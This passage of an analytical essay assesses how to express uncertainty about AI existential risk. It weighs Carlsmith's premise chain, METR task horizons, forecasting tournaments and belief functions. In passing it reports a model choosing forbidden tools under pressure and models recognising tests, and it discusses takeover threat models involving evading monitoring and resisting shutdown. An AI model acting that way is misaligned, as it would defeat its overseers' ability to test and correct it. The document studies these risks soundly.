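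The table's agreement column gives the range of the reviewers' answers, followed by the superforecasters' median. The last column applies the IPCC's 2010 rules, including criteria A to F.

| Premise | Original basis | Best evidence of 2025–26 | How direct it is | Agreement | Entry the IPCC's rules would permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Judged, from forecasts of AI progress | Measured length of the tasks AI can finish | Fairly direct | 10% to over 99%; 80% | Very likely (90–100%), high confidence |
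| Incentives | Judged, from how useful planning seems | AI's contribution to AI companies' own research | Fairly direct | 20–90%; 90% | High confidence, no probability |
| Alignment difficulty | Judged, from arguments about training and testing | Propensity tests on present models | Indirect | 0.1–80%; 58% | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| High-impact failures | Judged, from how companies and governments behave | The same tests | Very indirect | 10–95%; 25% | Limited evidence, low agreement |
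| Disempowerment | Judged, from how well people might correct failures | Tests of a few necessary abilities | Very indirect | Under 1% to 95%; 5% | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| Catastrophe | Judged, with little thought by his own account | None | Does not apply | 50–98%; 40% | None, because it is a value judgment |

Another team might rate some rows differently, for instance by calling the evidence on alignment difficulty "medium", but it would still have trouble justifying a probability for that row. The range for the last premise excludes one reviewer's answer because the reviewer may have misread the question.

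### Timelines and incentives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced many of the measurements behind the first row. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve for a model's chance of success against that time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

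In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she thought her forecast was much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that by November recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

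These measurements are imprecise. The 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

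The trend is therefore better supported than any single point on it, and the timelines premise depends mainly on the trend. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from one to the other takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current pace. If each doubling took ten times as long, the same increase would take about 17 years and still finish well before 2070.

The horizons don't show how far this progress extends to work that nobody can check automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Carlsmith's definition requires superiority at only some powerful tasks, and there are 44 years left to achieve it. "Very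 likely" seems defensible, and his 65% now looks low. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes the row fairly.

The superforecasters' answers may have depended on how the questions were worded. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a 40% chance of existing by then. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith doubts that this explains so large a gap.

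His main doubt about incentives was whether planning and strategic awareness would prove useful, since collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work instead. The success of general models at week-long tasks counts against that. Companies also have a strong reason to keep going, because a METR study mentioned by Newsroom America suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. We can infer the direction of the incentive from this, but "strong" has no unit or threshold. Criterion B therefore applies, and the row gets a confidence level but no probability.

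### Alignment difficulty

This premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. It would be false if safe systems were hard to build but unsafe ones were obviously unsafe, because nobody would want to deploy the unsafe ones. A test showing that a model misbehaves is therefore relevant to only part of the premise.

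*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's premises. According to AI Impacts' *New report*, the reviewer considered the conceptual arguments for power-seeking strong but could not find a clear example of an AI system seeking power.

Researchers have since recorded a good deal of misaligned behaviour. In the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues described earlier, o4-mini sometimes chose a forbidden tool, and did so far more often when the tool had a harmless-sounding name. An IPCC team could state with high confidence that some current models choose harmful options under pressure. But that finding needs a separate rating from Carlsmith's premise, because inferring the premise from it means extrapolating from choosing a tool to seeking power, and from a 2025 model to systems that may be built decades later with different training methods.

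Models' ability to recognise tests also affects both the likelihood and the confidence. Carlsmith kept his estimate as low as 40% partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system actively deceives its testers. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, that reason is weaker and the 40% should rise. But test recognition also makes every measured rate of misbehaviour less reliable. Apollo Research could not draw conclusions about Claude 4.6's alignment for this reason, and such an evaluation does not justify a specific new number.

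The reviewers' answers ranged from 0.1% to 80%. Another reviewer gave 95% to a similar premise that did not assume strong incentives. Criterion A applies because the evidence is limited and the answers are so far apart.

### Trillion-dollar failures and permanent disempowerment

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and somewhat more than Carlsmith's figure of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and prompt a response, but he also expects some companies to be reckless and others to follow them for fear of falling behind. The relevant evidence would concern how regulators, insurers and competing companies react to accidents that haven't happened yet, and a propensity test on a model provides almost none of it.

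Disempowerment is even harder to test. A system that took control of the world would presumably need to evade monitoring and resist shutdown, and researchers have tested both abilities. A very poor score on such tests would be a good reason to think present systems harmless in this respect. A high score establishes much less, because the system might not try to take control, and governments using other AI systems might be able to stop it. No trial can measure "permanently", because the word covers everything that happens after the trial ends.

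History offers some indirect evidence about correction. Carlsmith notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that societies have avoided human cloning. However, none of those technologies could resist being corrected. Superforecasters put disempowerment at 5%, one-eighth of Carlsmith's figure, and the reviewers ranged from under 1% to 95%. Criterion A applies to both rows.

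### A premise about values

Carlsmith gives 95% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' median is 40%. He regards this as substantially a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to them. Someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without human control could accept every factual premise and still reject this one.

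The disagreement cuts the total from 5.1% to 2.2%, even if the two sides agree about every event. Neither IPCC scale was designed for this kind of premise. It would be clearer to stop at disempowerment, report 5.4%, and let readers decide how bad that outcome would be.

### Publishing the number anyway

Four of the six premises would thus get neither a likelihood nor a confidence level, and a fifth would get only a confidence level. Nobody can multiply "very likely" by "limited evidence, low agreement", so there would be no overall probability. The premises can't all be true with a higher probability than any one of them, but the well-supported ones are close to 100%, so they don't provide a useful upper limit.

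An assessment that followed the rules strictly might report that companies will very likely be able to build such systems by 2070, and that they have strong reasons to do so. It would then describe what could make the systems seek power and what could stop them, without giving the probability of either. A minister could read all of it without learning whether the authors thought the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

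Carlsmith published his numbers because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" were worse. Numbers made it easier for people to disagree with him productively, and the later exchange supports this. The superforecasters' total was 1%, although they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. They were more optimistic only about what would follow. Without a probability for each premise, nobody would have known where the disagreement lay, and the total could have suggested that the superforecasters were simply more relaxed about AI.

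The IPCC's rules apply to teams that speak for a whole field. The individuals whose papers those teams draw on may publish any estimate they can defend. An AI panel that followed similar rules could cite Carlsmith's 5% as one person's judgment without giving a probability of its own.

The case against publishing an estimate is largely about how people use the number afterwards. Headline writers dropped the two words "low confidence" from the intelligence agencies' conclusions on COVID-19. Carlsmith's qualification takes several pages, so it is probably even more likely to be dropped. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that no amount of qualification helps, because a number with no sound method behind it still lends authority to whichever policy it seems to favour. An estimate that changes tenfold with its author's mood is also a poor basis for comparing AI with other risks, such as asteroids.

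These objections apply mainly to the total. The premise probabilities were useful in the exchange with the superforecasters, and readers can substitute their own for any of them. A sensible compromise is to publish the annotated rows and replace the 5% with the range of 1% to 40%, labelled as a judgment, because the range would be harder to quote as though it were a measurement.

### Changing one premise at a time

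The total is proportional to each premise, so halving any one of them halves the result. These are the effects of changing a single value in Carlsmith's chain:

| Premise | Original value | New value | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 95% | 7.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

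Even if the progress METR has measured justifies raising the timelines premise to 95%, that change increases the total by less than half. The two values for alignment difficulty differ by a factor of eight, and the reviewers' answers were even further apart. More capability testing can't do much to narrow these differences.

No premise can have a probability above 100%, so raising the estimate for alignment difficulty can bring the total only to 12.8%. Lowering it can change the total by a much larger factor, as one reviewer's 0.1% would bring the total down to about 0.01%.

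Holding the other values fixed can also mislead, because evidence that changes one premise may change others. The probability of high-impact failures already assumes that alignment is difficult, so it need not change merely because difficulty has become more probable. But suppose researchers discover that training reliably produces systems that hide their goals. Alignment difficulty might rise to 80%. Hidden goals would also make failures harder to notice and correct, so high-impact failures might rise to 85% and disempowerment to 60%. The total would then be 20%, twice the figure in the table.

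Forecasters may fail to account for such connections when they assign probabilities to a chain of premises. Carlsmith discusses this risk, along with the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities. If someone is 99% sure of each of three steps but writes 90% for each, the product falls from 97% to 73%. He tried to check his own consistency by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

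The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. This isn't necessarily an error, since the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products, and may be a number that hardly anyone in the group believes. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. Both medians are 20%, so their product is 4%, but two of the three people would get 18% by multiplying their own probabilities.

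A chain of premises can also leave out routes to the same outcome. A laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if those probabilities are right, and would add a percentage point or two.

Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes the more basic objection that the chain lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when an analyst could equally list what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. If safety requires three achievements, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 22%, which leaves a 78% risk. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing pushes people towards low estimates. The reverse framing could push them towards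 high ones.

### Confidence in the product

Giving a whole chain the confidence of its weakest premise often works for a single estimate such as 5%. If the probability assigned to alignment difficulty could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the total could be anywhere from 1.3% to 10.3%, even if the probabilities for every other premise were exactly right.

The rule assigns too little confidence when one premise has a very low probability that is well supported. Suppose an accident at a data centre can happen only if the building contains a certain faulty part, and inspectors have found the part in one of every 1,000 buildings. The accident also depends on several things that nobody understands. The chance of an accident at a randomly chosen data centre is no more than 0.1%, and that upper limit deserves high confidence even though estimates for the other premises deserve none.

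It is too lenient when several premises are weak. Six premises at 40% each have a product of 0.4%. If each premise could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the correct product could be anywhere from 0.006% (if all six are too high) to 26% (if all six are too low). Independent errors partly cancel, so the product would more typically be wrong by a factor of five or six, but that is still much worse than a factor of two.

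The rating should therefore apply to a particular claim about the product, such as "below 0.1%" or "between 1% and 10%". The weakest premise alone can't determine that rating, because the analyst also needs to know how far each weak premise could move the product, as in the Dutch diagram of paint emissions, and whether the errors are likely to have a common cause.

The well-supported premises in Carlsmith's chain have high probabilities, so they don't put a useful upper limit on the total. His estimates for the three premises with the weakest support could all be wrong for the same reason, for instance if he has misjudged how hard it is to notice deception. The total therefore deserves less confidence than any one of those three estimates.

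### "Dissolving" AI risk

One way to deal with uncertain premises is to replace each premise's single probability with a distribution. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, does this with a version of Carlsmith's chain. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Its version of the chain assumes that somebody has invented AGI, drops the 2070 deadline, and adds a premise that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

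The survey's average answers for the six premises were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. Asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. The author then picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were at least 50%. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%.

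Low answers have such a large effect because high ones can't make up for them. Five answers of 70% and one of 5% multiply to 0.8%. Changing one of the 70% answers to 100% raises the product only to 1.2%. With six draws, the computer often picks at least one very low answer.

This explains why so many of the results are small, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. That figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives a lot of weight to values close to zero. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.6%. If the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the ordinary mean is 10.1% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 2.2%. An insurer with 1,000 policies, half at each level of risk, should expect about 101 claims and would go bankrupt if it had budgeted for 22. The ordinary mean is also the right one for a decision about a single event, as in the example of the adviser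 who was unsure about the hostages.

The author replied to such criticism that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts, and that the distribution mattered more than any average. The first point has some merit, since the geometric mean has done well in comparisons of pooling methods. But the essay applies it after the computer has mixed different people's answers, so the items being pooled are no longer anybody's forecasts.

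The mixing is also a problem because it assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. If one respondent gives 20% for all six premises and another gives 90%, their own totals are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of about 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.8%, mostly because it creates combinations that neither person believes. When the author multiplied each real respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

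Critics also pointed out that the result depends on the survey's listing the conditions for catastrophe. If it had listed the conditions for safety, as Lifland prefers, the same random draws would have produced many results in which safety was very unlikely.

The essay calls its results "worlds" and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. This conclusion requires treating each answer as a rival hypothesis about a fixed physical chance, and the share of respondents who chose it as the probability that it is true. But the answers are opinions, so Harris's objection to the nested climate ranges applies here too. The spread shows how much 42 people disagreed. If they had all read the same persuasive article and answered 60% to every question, the method would have produced 4.7% with no spread, although none of them would have learned anything about whether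 an AI system can be stopped.

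## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on AI catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, and offered them money to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the main questions on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

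| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Neither the catastrophe question nor the extinction question was limited to misalignment.

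Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher for better predictions. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. The participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, although those groups had only 16 and 5 members. But a high reciprocal score shows that someone can predict other people's forecasts, not that their own forecasts are accurate. Superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

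After four months, hardly any participants had changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

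### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

Some critics thought the two sides had not talked enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. They debated online, and every two weeks they had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise each other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

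The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

In surveys at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, and that people would probably solve the control problems in time. The concerned group argued that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that companies have reasons to be careless, and that AI systems with almost any goal may find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. They also thought that many separate things would have to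 go right for humanity to survive. Lifland's objection to Carlsmith describes the same two framings, one listing the conditions for catastrophe and the other the conditions for safety.

Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to follow to their conclusions. The sceptics said they would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities in practice.

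The groups agreed closely on some related questions and were far apart on others:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI has a severe bad outcome, such as halving the population, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
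| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The disagreement was therefore largely about timing and about how much harm powerful AI would do in the first decades. The definition of catastrophe also affected the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so they would not count a world in which AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live on. Carlsmith would count that world as disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to expect that kind of takeover instead.

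The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change is small partly because a consistent sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise it to 1%. Another highly informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their minds.

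This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their own adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported updating their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the resolved questions show

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Forecasters had overestimated how quickly green technology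 would improve.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat a rule that always predicts no change. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about catastrophe, so the best forecasters so far include both worried and unworried people.

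More recent results on AI progress are similar. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

A record on benchmarks is good evidence about who understands the pace of AI, and so about a premise such as Carlsmith's timelines, but it is weaker evidence about who is closer to the truth on extinction. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration gave about 90% to powerful AI by 2100, so differing views on the pace of progress explain little of their disagreement. In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and raised this to 1% when told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The experts went from 2% to 6%. Correcting the superforecasters'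 mistake about timelines would therefore raise their estimate a good deal but leave it well below the experts'.

Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve won't help much either. Suppose an observer thinks the two groups' estimates of catastrophe by 2050 are equally likely to be right. The superforecasters gave a 99.27% chance of no catastrophe by then, and the experts gave 95%. If none happens, the observer should move only from 50% to about 51% in favour of the superforecasters. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the experts by about seven to one.

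Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts still beat simple historical averages on some 25-year questions. The experts were much less accurate on these than over short periods, and nobody has comparable results for 75-year forecasts.

The same gap affects AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds, including the conditional questions that make up almost all of a premise chain. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models, described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These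 forecasts are judgments in the same sense as a person's, even though a computer produces them.

### Newer panels and the wording of questions

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters each month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers May and June 2026. It used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, but asked for separate answers depending on how fast AI improves before 2030. The experts' medians were:

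| AI progress before 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional answers are more useful than a single total because readers can apply their own view of AI progress. The estimates depend even more on the threshold for disaster than on the pace of progress. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so "a major AI disaster" could be likely or very unlikely depending on how much harm the question specifies.

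Because the panel questions the same people repeatedly, its results can also show whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart about AI's importance by 2040. They used a scale on which the rise of humans ranks as 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The institute's summaries of these two rounds give no response rates.

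The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, drew answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. If worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others, the median for the whole field could be quite different from the survey's.

Question wording also changed the results. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group was asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen. The survey's forecast date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*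 (2026) notes that the 2047 median was much earlier than in previous surveys, and that it is unclear whether researchers were responding to real progress or repeating an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, requesting odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages made their estimates about a million times smaller. In the discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee said the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such risks.

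Survey results can also be misreported. One question in the new panel's first report asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out in comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

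### Agreement without independence

A survey can measure a group's belief quite precisely while providing little evidence of whether the belief is right. One reader of the tournament results noticed that the 95% intervals around the medians for total extinction risk were narrow. Another replied that the intervals describe only what the median member of each group would say and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Surveying more people would narrow the intervals further without adding evidence about AI.

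The IPCC rates agreement separately from evidence because experts can agree while relying on the same flawed evidence. If 30 people independently measure a table, their errors tend to cancel out, but if 30 experts have read the same five papers, a mistake in those papers can affect all of their estimates. When the errors of n estimates have an average correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 30 experts' estimates is as reliable as that of 1.9 independent ones, and increasing the number of experts to 3,000 raises this only to 2.0.

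Nobody can measure that correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe without outcomes, but there are reasons to think it is substantial. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had all received the same reading list on AI risk. Dropout may also have made the groups more uniform, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left the tournament early.

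Shared reading is harmless if what people read is sound. Climate scientists also read each other's papers, but those papers rest on data from thermometers, satellites and ice cores, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. Estimates of AI catastrophe have less evidence of this kind behind them. If experts all gave estimates between 2% and 4%, with a median of 3%, agreement would be high, but the median would still be based on judgment.

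### Is there a reference class?

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster can count. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no such class, and that forecasters who choose one anyway are relying on intuition. The adversarial collaboration supports them, because the class each side picked largely determined its answer. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

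They add that it is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events whose real chance is 0.01%. Even if none happens, it takes about 300 independent questions before the record looks suspicious, because a run of 300 with no events would still occur 5% of the time if the 1% were correct. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the journalist Tim Harford (2026) more bluntly calls such a probability a made-up number that saves people from keeping many considerations in mind.

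One reply is that nearly every interesting forecast involves choosing among imperfect reference classes. A concerned participant in the collaboration argued that when different classes give different answers, a forecaster should avoid starting from an extreme one. Such disagreement is a reason to give a wide range, but forecasters can still give an estimate. They aren't totally ignorant, since opponents agreed closely on whether powerful AI would arrive, so the objection Peirce would have raised, that a number based on total ignorance is meaningless, doesn't apply.

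A government has to decide whether to act, and its decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that the government values at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk exceeds 0.02%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that.

This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. The minister might have rejected the rule because it probably wouldn't work or because, as they object, it would restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people reject. They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, including a negligible one. Choosing such policies also doesn't require a precise estimate. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both above 0.02%, so both groups could support the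 same $10 billion rule. One sceptic similarly wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

A rule that cost $1 trillion and had the same effect would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 2%. The two groups would disagree about that rule, and the minister could not determine which group to believe from their forecasting records or the size of a survey.

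## Belief and plausibility reported alongside probability

Forecasters who give catastrophe a 25% chance may have a lot of evidence on both sides or hardly any. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking them about the evidence on each side separately. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which grew out of a 1967 paper by the statistician Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer.

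### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn explains the idea with the half-seen die mentioned earlier. Of the three faces the player has seen, one has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers are reasonable for rolling a star:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour. The player knows of one star among six faces, so belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two faces are certainly blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
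- Probability is an estimate of how often a star would come up. One of the three faces seen has a star, so Lohn puts it at 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, measures the player's ignorance. Belief, plausibility and probability would all be equal if the player saw every face of the die.

The probabilities of a star and a blank must add up to one, but the beliefs need not, because the theory lets an analyst assign weight (or "mass") to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Here the belief in a star is 1/6 and the belief in a blank is 2/6. The analyst assigns the remaining mass of 3/6, which represents the unseen faces, to "star or blank". The belief in A, Bel(A), is the sum of the masses m(B) for every set B contained in A, and the plausibility of A is Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

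Most questions have no faces to count, so the masses need another source. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer gives the example of a witness, Betty, who reports that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he has a 90% belief that the tree fell. The other 10% supports neither that the tree fell nor that it didn't, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

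### Confidence triplets

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, Lohn ignores I and calculates C/(C + N).

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
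| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The last two experts would both answer "25%" in a survey. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second claims to know almost nothing, but has slightly more evidence against a catastrophe than for one.

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group from the adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 differ by a factor of 250. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks their arguments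 suggest the two groups' beliefs did differ.

A headline that gave only the third triplet's 99.7% plausibility for catastrophe would mislead readers more than one that gave only the 25%. The same triplet makes the absence of catastrophe 99.9% plausible, and under total ignorance every claim is 100% plausible. Lohn expects "alarmingly large" plausibility figures for AI and thinks they may lead to more aggressive policy.

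### Turning a triplet into a probability

Lohn's rule amounts to assuming that the unseen faces have stars in the same proportion as the seen ones. *The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) lists it as the "relative belief" rule, along with several alternatives. The best-known alternative, from Philippe Smets, divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes, so with two outcomes the probability is C + I/2.

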